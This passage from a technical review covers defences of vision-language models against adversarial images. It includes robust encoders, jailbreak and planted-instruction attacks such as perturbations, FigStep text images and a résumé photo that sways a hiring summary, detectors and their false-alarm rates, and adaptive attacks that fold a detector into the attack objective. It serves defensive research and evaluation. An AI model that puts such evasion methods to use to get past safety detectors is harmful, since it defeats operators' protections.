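CLIP's output probably depends in part on faint patterns that an attacker can change. Suppose that one number in CLIP's embedding of a clean picture includes a contribution $w$ from such a pattern, and that an attacker can shift this contribution by up to $\eta$. Let the hardened encoder keep a share $c$ of it, between 0 and 1. Its largest error, compared with CLIP's clean value, is

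$$(1-c)\,|w| + c\,\eta \;\ge\; \min(|w|,\,\eta)$$

With $c = 1$, the clean output is exactly CLIP's, but the attacker can still move it by $\eta$. Setting $c = 0$ prevents the attacker from moving the output through this pattern, but the clean output then differs from CLIP's by $|w|$, and a projector trained on CLIP will misinterpret it. No value of $c$ removes both errors. But the error in the clean output matters much less if the developer retrains the projector and language model, which can learn to use the new vectors.

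*What Makes VLMs Robust?* gives some idea of where hardened encoders drop such patterns. When CLIP's layers were replaced step by step with those of FARE or TeCoA, robustness levelled off early, and much of it came from the embedding layer and first attention block. These layers come before the encoder does most of its mixing of information between patches.

Researchers continue to refine the swap. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) follows CLIP's original training recipe instead of TeCoA's label classification. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also compares hardened CLIP encoders by placing them in LLaVA. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the Finetune Like You Pretrain method classified clean pictures better than TeCoA throughout, but that FARE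 did better still on most measures. FARE's direct tie to CLIP's output evidently preserves clean accuracy well, even if it limits robustness.

### Robust from pretraining onwards

Malik and colleagues also tested vision encoders that are not fine-tuned versions of CLIP's. AdvXLCLIP learned from web-scale pairs of images and text, as CLIP did, but with adversarial training. AdvXL had the same pretraining, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet labels. A smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, was trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. The researchers trained LLaVA with each encoder in the standard two stages, so the projector and language model could adapt to it.

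The strongest attack in this evaluation runs for 100 steps against several correct answers in turn, drops the pictures on which it has already succeeded, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, each with 500 pictures.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
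|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.89 | 32.93 | 44.58 | 21.28 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L kept 43 per cent of its clean caption score under attack, compared with 15 per cent for FARE and 1 per cent for CLIP. That is a large improvement, but the attack still removed more than half of the score. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain its lead over FARE.

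Malik and colleagues blame FARE's limited robustness on its closeness to CLIP. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because AdvXLCLIP was also trained on far more data. ViT-B/16 wasn't constrained to stay close to CLIP and still did worse than FARE, so removing that constraint is not enough by itself, although ViT-B/16's smaller size may have contributed. The clearest evidence about data comes from the H models, which are the same size. AdvXLCLIP-H averaged 100.0 on clean captions and 44.2 under attack, against 82.9 and 32.9 for AdvXL-H. AdvXL-H's extra training on ImageNet labels seems to have removed information needed for captioning.

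The choice of attack also greatly affects measured robustness. When the attack was run once against one correct answer, FARE's average caption score at 8/255 was 39.0, three times its score under the stronger attack.

Malik and colleagues first screened candidate encoders with a test that took less compute than training a full multimodal model for each one. They trained a single linear layer to map a robust encoder's output into CLIP's embedding space, then measured how well the mapped output classified perturbed images using CLIP's text embeddings. Encoders with adversarial pretraining on images and text did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did much worse, which matched the later LLaVA results.

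Running a robust encoder alongside ordinary CLIP restored LLaVA's clean performance but lost nearly all the protection, because the attacker only has to corrupt the weaker encoder's vectors. With a fully retrained LLaVA and the single-run attack at 8/255, AdvXL-G alone scored 75.6 on COCO captions, compared with 10.9 when paired with CLIP.

Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2025 with ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from the start of its pretraining on image-text pairs. On COCO captioning, LLaVA with ΔCLIP scored 120.1 on clean images and 76.4 on images perturbed at 8/255, compared with 106.8 and 30.4 for FARE. This comparison is less even than the one with AdvXLCLIP-L, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than the CLIP encoder that FARE hardens and takes larger images. The two studies also used different samples and different versions of FARE, so their scores are not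 directly comparable, but both found a large gain from adversarial pretraining.

### Training the rest of the model

The same min-max formula can be applied to the whole multimodal model by replacing the encoder's loss with the model's own training loss. Malik and colleagues did this during LLaVA's second training stage, with a three-step search at 4/255. They kept the encoder frozen and updated only the projector and language model.

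| Starting encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The failure with ordinary CLIP may arise because an attacker at 4/255 can push CLIP's vectors so far that they no longer indicate what is in the picture. The language model then has to predict captions from vectors that could represent almost anything. It can lower its loss by relying less on the picture and more on common caption wording, which would also harm its answers about clean pictures. Malik and colleagues similarly suggest that training on fragile features destabilises the link between vision and language.

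Freezing the encoder can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues let the encoder change during this kind of training, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, but when they started from ordinary CLIP, they still got "a completely crashed model".

With a robust encoder, the perturbed vectors still carry much of the right information, so the language model can learn from them. Caption scores rose by a modest 1.9 points under attack but fell 4 points on clean pictures. The tradeoff was better for questions, where scores rose 4.3 points under attack and fell 2.5 on clean pictures. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, perhaps because training with a short three-step search on LLaVA's data weakened the robustness gained in long pretraining.

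Wang and colleagues found larger gains when the extra training used a larger perturbation budget. With ΔCLIP, training the whole model at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 41.1 to 52.4 per cent. On clean images, VQAv2 accuracy fell from 74.8 to 69.5 per cent and the COCO captioning score fell from 120.1 to 108.6. The same model was also the most resistant to attacks that try to force it to output a given sentence, which succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time at 16/255.

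### Effects on jailbreaks

A robust encoder should make it harder for an adversarial image to weaken refusal, even though none of these methods trains a model to refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B and counted how many of 40 harmful prompts received a harmful answer.

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
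| TeCoA | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

At 16/255, the attack added 12 harmful answers with CLIP and two with FARE. The hardened encoders were trained only on perturbations of 4/255, so some of their protection extended to perturbations four times that size. They did not stop LLaVA from answering the harmful prompts it already answered without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that a better attack might produce more harmful answers.

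Malik and colleagues' appendix supports that caution. They used about 1,200 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and counted the answers that an automatic classifier scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, whole model trained | 196 | 252 | 261 |

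At 128/255, FARE produced more toxic answers than ordinary CLIP. The two AdvXLCLIP-L models stayed low at every budget, with toxic answers to between 16 and 23 per cent of the prompts. But the table has no results for an unaltered picture, so we can't tell how many of these answers the attack caused. CLIP's count also fell between 16/255 and 64/255, although a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The search evidently didn't find the most effective picture each time, so small differences between models may be due to luck. The classifier detects toxic language, so the test also provides little evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

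### Adding noise when the model runs

The operator of a finished model may not have time for adversarial training. Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture just before LLaVA with ordinary CLIP processed it. The noise hardly changed performance on clean pictures, and it raised performance under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models.

Their explanation is that a computed perturbation puts the picture's features in an unstable position. When they added noise, the features of attacked pictures moved much further than those of clean ones, a measure they call feature drift. The noise also moved the attacked pictures' features toward those of the clean originals. After the projector, the average cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. In the model with AdvXLCLIP-L and whole-model training, this similarity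 was already about 0.95, which left little to repair, and noise barely changed it.

Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, but their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of what happens to the picture at inference. Noise still helped when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the picture, but the researchers state that the gain does not extend to adaptive attackers with full white-box access. Noise is therefore a reasonable stopgap against attackers who did not anticipate it, but a poor reason to trust an open model whose whole pipeline is public.

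Telling LLaVA that the image might be adversarially perturbed helped much less. With ordinary CLIP, it brought only marginal gains under the strong attack.

### Compute, fine detail and readable words

Training FARE takes only two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2 per cent of the compute that trained CLIP, according to Schlarmann and colleagues. ΔCLIP needed about 5.8 billion training examples and a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors, and the whole-model training then took another day and a half on 32 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues saved compute by starting with pictures 112 pixels wide and a two-step search, then increasing the picture size and the number of steps in stages. Most developers would have to download such an encoder, and the published ones follow CLIP's design. Malik and colleagues tested theirs in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, so it is unclear how much adversarial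 pretraining would help a current model built on SigLIP 2.

The loss of fine detail is harder to avoid. A perturbation of 4/255 can darken a light pixel by four steps and lighten its dark neighbour by four, which erases any contrast of eight steps or less. An encoder trained to give the same output for all such pictures has to ignore faint edges, including real ones. Malik and colleagues' tests with damaged pictures are consistent with this. Between the mildest and most severe fog, COCO caption scores fell by 14 per cent with CLIP, 84 per cent with FARE and 61 per cent with AdvXLCLIP-L. For reduced contrast, the falls were 31, 94 and 95 per cent. Robust encoders did better than CLIP on some other kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression.

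Robust encoders also make the model worse at reading text in pictures. Accuracy on clean TextVQA pictures was 42.9 per cent with CLIP, 31.0 with FARE and 22.6 with AdvXL-G. AdvXLCLIP-L reached 39.0 and the larger AdvXLCLIP-H 42.3, so adversarial pretraining can preserve reading, but under the strongest attack even AdvXLCLIP-H fell to 17.8. ΔCLIP scored 45.1, against 46.1 for CLIP at the same picture size, but whole-model training at 8/255 lowered its score to 38.9.

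These defenses cover only perturbations within a set limit on pixel changes. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained CLIP encoders resist perturbations within such a limit that are designed to work on many images, but concludes that this training does not give comprehensive robustness. Visible patches and written words exceed that limit. Adversarial training also has no error to correct when a harmful request is written in an image, because an encoder should represent the words an image contains.

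A robust encoder may push attackers towards readable content. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust models at 16/255, parts of the target sentence seemed to appear in the perturbed pictures as visible text. Drawing the words was apparently among the best options left once fragile patterns stopped working. The researchers suggest, but did not test, also training on pictures with misleading words, which could teach a model to recognize an apple despite an "iPod" label.

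## Detecting attacked images from pixels, embeddings and hidden states

A detector leaves the model unchanged, unlike adversarial training, which alters the encoder's weights. It computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold, so that the operator can block the request or check it more closely. Every detector relies on the assumption that an attack must disturb a particular quantity, and it will miss attacks that don't.

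Most papers on detection report a measure called AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{attacked}}) > s(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one and accept its false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

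A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked inputs follow two normal distributions of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.95, the detector catches only half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 22 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false alarms, it would need an AUROC of about 0.998.

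### Pixels and frequencies

The simplest detectors examine the picture before any model processes it. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry smooth shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The paper's pixel score averages the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy with a measure of how evenly that energy is spread over all frequencies.

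They tested the pixel score on perturbed images made for LLaVA-1.6-7B. Some images carried planted instructions, such as telling the model to answer with a political slant or add spam, and the others were jailbreaks made with Qi and colleagues' method. The score's AUROC was 0.865 on the planted instructions and 0.873 on the jailbreaks. The energy ratio alone reached about 0.66, so most of the signal came from the spread.

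This approach depends on the attack leaving unusual frequencies in the picture. Computed noise often leaves them, but a picture of a written request may have the same frequencies as any scanned page. A detector called CIDER (unrelated to the caption score CIDEr) has a similar limit. It removes noise from the picture and measures how much the match between picture and text changes. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with false alarms held to 5 per cent. CIDER detected 77 per cent of the perturbed pictures but only 1 per cent of FigStep's pictures of written requests.

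Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly contradictory result in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*. Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, however, and they did not hold CIDER's false alarms to a fixed rate. In their tests, CIDER cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 84.0 to 15.6 per cent. But LLaVA's accuracy on photographs taken by blind people also fell with CIDER on, from 56.2 to 35.2 per cent, so the detector was probably flagging many clean pictures.

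### The encoder's embeddings

DE-FIVE's second score comes from the target model's own vision encoder. It hides 99 per cent of the picture at random, encodes what is left, repeats this 50 times and compares the average with the embedding of the whole picture:

$$h_r(x) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} E\big(C_i(x)\big) - E(x)$$

Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th random mask and $t$ is the number of masks. The detector averages $h_r$ over 32 known attacked pictures, then scores a new picture by the cosine similarity between its $h_r$ and that average. This assumes that an attack makes the embedding change in a characteristic way when parts of the picture are masked, much like the feature drift that Malik and colleagues measured with noise.

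This score reached an AUROC of 0.922 on planted instructions and 0.929 on jailbreaks, about 0.06 better than the pixel score. A weighted mix of the two scores reached 0.954 and 0.952, and 0.960 for jailbreaks on a second model, Phi-3-Vision. Zhong and colleagues chose the best-performing weight for each kind of attack, but this made little difference, since a fixed weight of 10 per cent on the pixel score would have produced 0.950 and 0.952 on LLaVA.

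A bigger problem is that the planted-instruction test had 300 attacked pictures but only 25 clean ones, so a single false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by four percentage points. The 20 questions paired with each picture don't enlarge the sample, because neither score uses the question. Zhong and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and they report no test in which the 32 reference pictures came from one kind of attack and the test pictures from another. All their attacks were computed perturbations, so the results don't show whether either score can detect attacks that use readable text or harmful scenes.

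### Agreement between the picture and the text

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an attack has made a model misdescribe a picture. It gives the model's caption to an image generator, then compares the generated picture with the original using separate image encoders, mostly versions of CLIP. If the cosine similarity is low, it flags the original as possibly attacked.

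They tested it on attacks that cause false descriptions, including Zhao, Pang and colleagues' targeted attack. On four older models, a version with five fixed encoders caught 78 to 91 per cent of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged roughly 9 to 22 per cent of clean ones. With equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, accuracy was at most 85 per cent on LLaVA and 67 per cent on MiniGPT-4. The attack may have changed MiniGPT-4's captions less, leaving less to detect.

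One result shows why the comparison needs an encoder that the attacker did not use. On the model UniDiffuser, the comparison caught 87 to 92 per cent of attacked pictures with each of four CLIP encoders, but with a fifth it caught 37 per cent and flagged 64 per cent of clean ones. With the fifth encoder, attacked pictures matched the images generated from their captions more closely than clean pictures matched theirs. This is probably because the attack was prepared on that encoder, so the attacked picture's embedding already matched the false scene generated from the caption.

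MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per picture, or 1.2 seconds with a faster, slightly less accurate image generator.

FlowGuard, the detector by Yeon and colleagues, compares the model's predictions with each other. It runs the model three times: with the user's text alone, with the picture and the neutral request "Describe this image", and with the picture and the user's text together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first word of the answer, written here as $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{tv}$. From these it computes four numbers:

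$$\begin{aligned}
U_v &= D_{\text{KL}}(P_{tv}\,\|\,P_t), & U_t &= D_{\text{KL}}(P_{tv}\,\|\,P_v),\\
R &= 1-\text{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v), & S &= \tfrac12\big(H(P_t)+H(P_v)\big)-H(P_{tv})
\end{aligned}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ and JSD measure how much two distributions differ, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $U_v$ is large when adding the picture changes the prediction a lot, and $U_t$ is large when adding the user's text does. $R$ measures agreement between text and picture. $S$ is positive when combining them makes the model more certain, as with a photograph of a cat and the question "What is this?". Yeon and colleagues found that attacks often make $S$ negative. It was the most useful of $U_v$, $U_t$, $R$ and $S$, with an AUROC above 0.88 by itself.

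A simple anomaly detector learns the normal range of the four numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about pictures, without training on any attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, it had an average AUROC of 0.942 and wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of clean inputs. It reduced the success rate of Qi and colleagues' perturbations from 51.0 to 6.1 per cent and that of FigStep from 84.0 to 7.2 per cent. A text jailbreak that fills the prompt with fake dialogues still succeeded 14.2 per cent of the time, down from 58.4 per cent.

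Training on attacks did worse. A classifier that learned from the same four numbers on one set of attacks reached an AUROC of 0.982 on that set, but 0.612 and 0.558 on two others. FlowGuard's anomaly detector scored 0.915, 0.878 and 0.885. (Another table in the paper gives at least 0.90 for every attack on all three sets, so these last figures may be a little low.)

FlowGuard needs only the probabilities of the first word, which some providers partly disclose. With the partial probabilities available for GPT-4.1-mini, attacks still succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time on average.

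### The language model's hidden states

Work on the jailbreak direction suggests that a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Some detectors therefore check the language model's activations, also called hidden states, for signs that it has recognised one. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) converts the activation at the last input token into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as the model's output layer would. It then measures the cosine similarity between these scores and a vector that marks about 20 words connected with refusal, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". Finally, it adds up the similarity over the layers that respond most to unsafe requests, which are layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

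The method needs no training beyond choosing the words and layers with a few examples. Its average AUROC over two text tests and two picture tests was 0.922 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. On LLaVA, it was 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench's pictures but 0.846 for FigStep's. Jiang and colleagues did not test computed perturbations or report false-alarm rates.

Gan and colleagues got much weaker results from HiddenDetect. At a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent, it caught 55 per cent of FigStep pictures and 34 per cent of perturbed ones on LLaVA-1.5. The choice of attacks probably explains more of the gap than the difference in model versions. Gan and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the model, while Jiang and colleagues used whole test sets, which presumably include requests the model would refuse. A detector based on refusal words should do best on those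 requests, where it is least needed. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker in jailbreaks and peaked in later layers.

Gan and colleagues' own detector uses what they call JailNeurons, the neurons that a jailbreak depends on. For each layer, they take successful jailbreaks and learn a mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron, that turns the harmful answer into a refusal:

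$$\min_{m}\; \lambda\|m\|_1 + L_{\text{refusal}}\big((1-m)\odot h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activation vector, $\odot$ multiplies it by $1-m$ element by element, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is low when the model starts with a word like "Sorry". The first term keeps the mask small, so only important neurons get high values. The masks serve only to select neurons, although they resemble feature suppression. When the detector runs, it reads the selected neurons from several layers without changing them, and a simple classifier decides whether the input is an attack.

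The table gives the percentage of successful attacks the detector caught while keeping its false alarm rate at 5 per cent or less. JailBreakV is a mixed collection of jailbreaks, and the perturbed images come from a gradient-based attack.

| Training attacks | Model | JailBreakV | FigStep | Perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 94.2 |
| JailBreakV | Janus-Pro | 99.6 | 100 | 85.3 |
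| FigStep | LLaVA-1.5 | 73.2 | 100 | 52.4 |
| FigStep | Janus-Pro | 83.8 | 100 | 77.6 |

JailBreakV includes pictures like FigStep's, so the perturbed pictures are the only unseen attack in the first two rows. The detector generalises well when trained on varied attacks but poorly when trained on a single kind. Gan and colleagues had found the same problem with classifiers trained on all the neurons of one layer. These were nearly perfect on familiar attacks, but at every layer their accuracy fell below 80 per cent on at least one unfamiliar set.

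Unfamiliar attacks can reverse a detector's judgement. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests a version of GradSafe, which looks for unusual gradients. On LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.969 for HADES but 0.056 for UMK, which prepares an image and a text together. With UMK, GradSafe rated the attacked input as safer than the clean one in about 94 per cent of comparisons. The paper's own detector scored at least 0.9997 on all five attacks. Such near-perfect scores can arise because the clean and attacked inputs differ in style, so they need checking on ordinary traffic.

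### The final answer

A jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, whether the picture contained computed noise, a written request or a code of symbols. A classifier that reads only the answer can therefore catch previously unseen attacks, and a perturbation cannot act on it directly because it never receives the picture. It still has to recognise the harm, which OpenAI's moderation filter mostly failed to do in Wan and colleagues' comparison.

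ECSO, an earlier defence, prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, ECSO replaces the picture with a caption and generates a new answer. In Yeon and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, ECSO cut the success rate of Qi and colleagues' perturbations from 51.0 to 6.7 per cent, but that of the fake-dialogue jailbreak only from 58.4 to 57.1 per cent. One likely reason is that removing the picture leaves a text attack in place.

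ECSO was less effective when used only as a detector. Gan and colleagues found that it detected 63 per cent of perturbed pictures and 60 per cent of FigStep pictures on LLaVA-1.5, but only 12 per cent of FigStep pictures on Janus-Pro. Small models seem to be bad at evaluating their own answers, which is a reason to use a separate classifier.

In Yeon and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the request and the picture instead of the answer, so it had to infer what the two meant together. With it in place, UMK succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time on MM-SafetyBench but 28.4 per cent on VLSU, a test set in which the harm often appears only when picture and text are combined.

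Answer classifiers miss false descriptions because the text looks harmless. When Zini and colleagues made a model describe a tank as an ambulance, the error was visible only to someone who also had the picture. Many planted instructions also produce answers that look harmless. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an altered photograph on a résumé makes a model tell a hiring manager that the candidate is highly recommended for interview, which is an ordinary sentence in a summary of a job application.

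### Which detectors use the encoder

Among these detectors, only DE-FIVE reads the target model's vision encoder.

| Detector | What it reads | What an attack must disturb | Kinds of picture attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FIVE | Pixels and the target's encoder | Frequencies, or the embedding's response to masking | Perturbations |
| MirrorCheck | The caption, plus separate image encoders | The match between caption and picture | Perturbations causing false descriptions |
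| FlowGuard | First-word probabilities | The normal relation between text and picture | Perturbations, readable text, colour codes |
| HiddenDetect | Language model's hidden states | The signal linked to refusal | Readable text, generated scenes |
| JailNeurons | Language model's hidden states | Neurons that jailbreaks depend on | Perturbations, readable text, mixed collection |

Knowledge of the encoder has so far shown no clear advantage in detecting jailbreak images. On perturbations made with Qi and colleagues' method, DE-FIVE had an AUROC of 0.952, and FlowGuard, which has no access to the encoder, had 0.952 to 0.954. The comparison is rough because the tests used different versions of LLaVA and different images.

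An attack that causes a false description may leave the language model's computation entirely normal, for example when a perturbed image of a tank produces the vectors of an ambulance. There is no harmful request to detect, and the model's predictions can agree with each other because they all rest on the same wrong vectors. HiddenDetect, JailNeurons and FlowGuard would probably miss such an attack, though none was tested on one. Detecting it requires evidence from before the language model, such as the pixels or the encoder's response to masking, or from a second encoder that represents the image correctly.

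### When attacks are rare

Suppose that one picture in 10,000 is attacked, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false alarms. Out of a million pictures, 100 are attacked and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pictures. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.9 per cent. In general,

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

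where $\pi$ is the share of pictures that are attacked, TPR the share of attacks caught and FPR the false-alarm rate.

The next table applies this formula to published results. Yeon and colleagues report how often attacks succeed but not how many attacks FlowGuard flags, so the table estimates its detection rates from the drop in average attack success. In the strict setting, they used a higher threshold. The detectors were tested on different attacks, so the table does not rank them.

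| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right, 1 in 10,000 attacked | Alarms that are right, 1 in 100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| MirrorCheck on BLIP-2 | 89% | 11% | 0.08% | 7.5% |
| JailNeurons on LLaVA, unseen attacks | 94% | 2% | 0.5% | 32% |
| FlowGuard, default | 88% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 27% |
| FlowGuard, strict | 78% | 0.1% | 7% | 89% |

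Overall accuracy hides this problem because, when 99.9 per cent of pictures are clean, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate. Fares and colleagues conclude that MirrorCheck stays reliable when attacks are rare, but they base this on its performance improving as the share of clean pictures rises from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

A service that receives mostly harmless pictures should therefore not block a user or close an account because of one alarm. It can instead run a second check that would be too slow to use on every picture, such as MirrorCheck's 15-second comparison. If two detectors each caught 95 per cent of attacks with 1 per cent false alarms, and their errors were independent, 47 per cent of the pictures flagged by both would be real attacks. In practice the errors will overlap, since an unusual but harmless picture may set off both. An agent can respond to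 an alarm by asking the user to confirm before it sends an email or runs a command, so a false alarm causes little inconvenience.

Alarms are also more likely to be correct where attacks are more common. If an account has already sent several refused requests, one in 100 of its pictures might be an attack, and about half of the alarms in the worked example would then be correct.

If one picture in 10,000 is attacked, a detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks can flag no more than about one clean picture in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate is that low would require testing about 32,000 clean pictures without a false alarm, while DE-FIVE's two tests used 25 and 200 clean pictures.

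## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most published detection rates are measured on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who has read the paper, or downloaded an open model with its defence attached, can design one that evades it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers on image classifiers. Each detector relied on some property that attacked pictures seemed to share. Many missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner then wrote an attack objective to suit each detector and broke all ten, which showed that these properties were not intrinsic to attacked pictures. Newer detectors for multimodal models look for other properties, such as an unusual response to masking, and an attacker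 can try to remove those too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Some defences stop an attack only by making the attacker's gradients useless, leaving the model as easy to fool as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues studied the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and got past seven.

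The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can obscure the gradients an attacker uses. It may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. It may be random, so that the gradients change on every run. Or it may pass its output back through a network many times, which can make the gradients vanish or explode.

The harmful pictures still exist in all three cases, and the attacker only needs a better estimate of the slopes. For a rounding step, the attacker can run the real defence forwards and use a smooth approximation to compute the slopes. Rando and colleagues tried two kinds of approximation, and only one produced pictures that worked on the unmodified Chameleon. A tester who had tried only the other would have wrongly concluded that Chameleon was immune.

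Against a random defence, the attacker averages the slopes over $K$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,\, r_k)$$

Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is 1 and the defence's randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. A single draw gives the right sign 54 per cent of the time. Averaging 400 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right sign 98 per cent of the time. The attack then takes 400 times as much computing, which may deter some attackers but doesn't make the model robust. The tester should also score each finished picture over many fresh draws, because a user who can resend a picture needs only one favourable draw.

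### Building the defence into the attack

The tester first writes down what the attacker knows. For an open model, the attacker knows everything, including the defence's code. An operator can reasonably expect to keep the defence's random draws secret, since each picture gets a new one, but should assume that the design will leak.

The defence then becomes part of the attack's objective. For a detector that raises an alarm when its score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the tester can solve

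$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L_{\text{goal}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; s(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{goal}}$ is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to evading the detector. The second term is zero whenever the detector raises no alarm, so evading it by a wider margin doesn't improve the score. An attempt succeeds only if the model gives the wanted answer and the detector raises no alarm. If the defence cleans the picture or edits activations, the tester computes the gradients through that step as well.

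A test needs to give the attacker as much freedom as a real attacker would have. This includes using a different picture for each request, which Wei and colleagues did not allow when they tested JRS-Rem.

Next, the tester raises the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds. The resulting curve of success rate against budget shows where the defence fails, which a single success rate at 8/255 can't do. The tester should also try kinds of attack that the defence's designers did not use, such as visible patches, readable text and meaningful scenes.

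A model that refuses every request with a picture has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also has to measure accuracy on clean pictures and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Ordinary photographs are too easy a test, so the harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous and some with receipts, forms and screenshots full of text.

### Signs that the attack is too weak

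A larger perturbation budget can't make the best possible attack less successful, because a budget of 8/255 includes every perturbation within 4/255. If the measured success rate falls as the budget grows, as the count of toxic answers did for ordinary CLIP in Malik and colleagues' test, the search has missed perturbations that work. A rate that stays flat well below 100 per cent is also suspicious.

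If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change a photograph, they can replace it with a real picture of something else, so an attack that aims at a false description should nearly always succeed. But a language model might refuse a jailbreak request whatever picture comes with it, so a jailbreak success rate that levels off below 100 per cent may reflect real resistance.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because an attacker who holds the weights can also use any black-box method. If images made with a surrogate model work better than images made with the defended model's own gradients, those gradients are misleading. For the same reason, random search should not beat a gradient attack with the same budget. A single-step attack should not beat a hundred-step one either, since the longer search can keep the best image it finds along the way.

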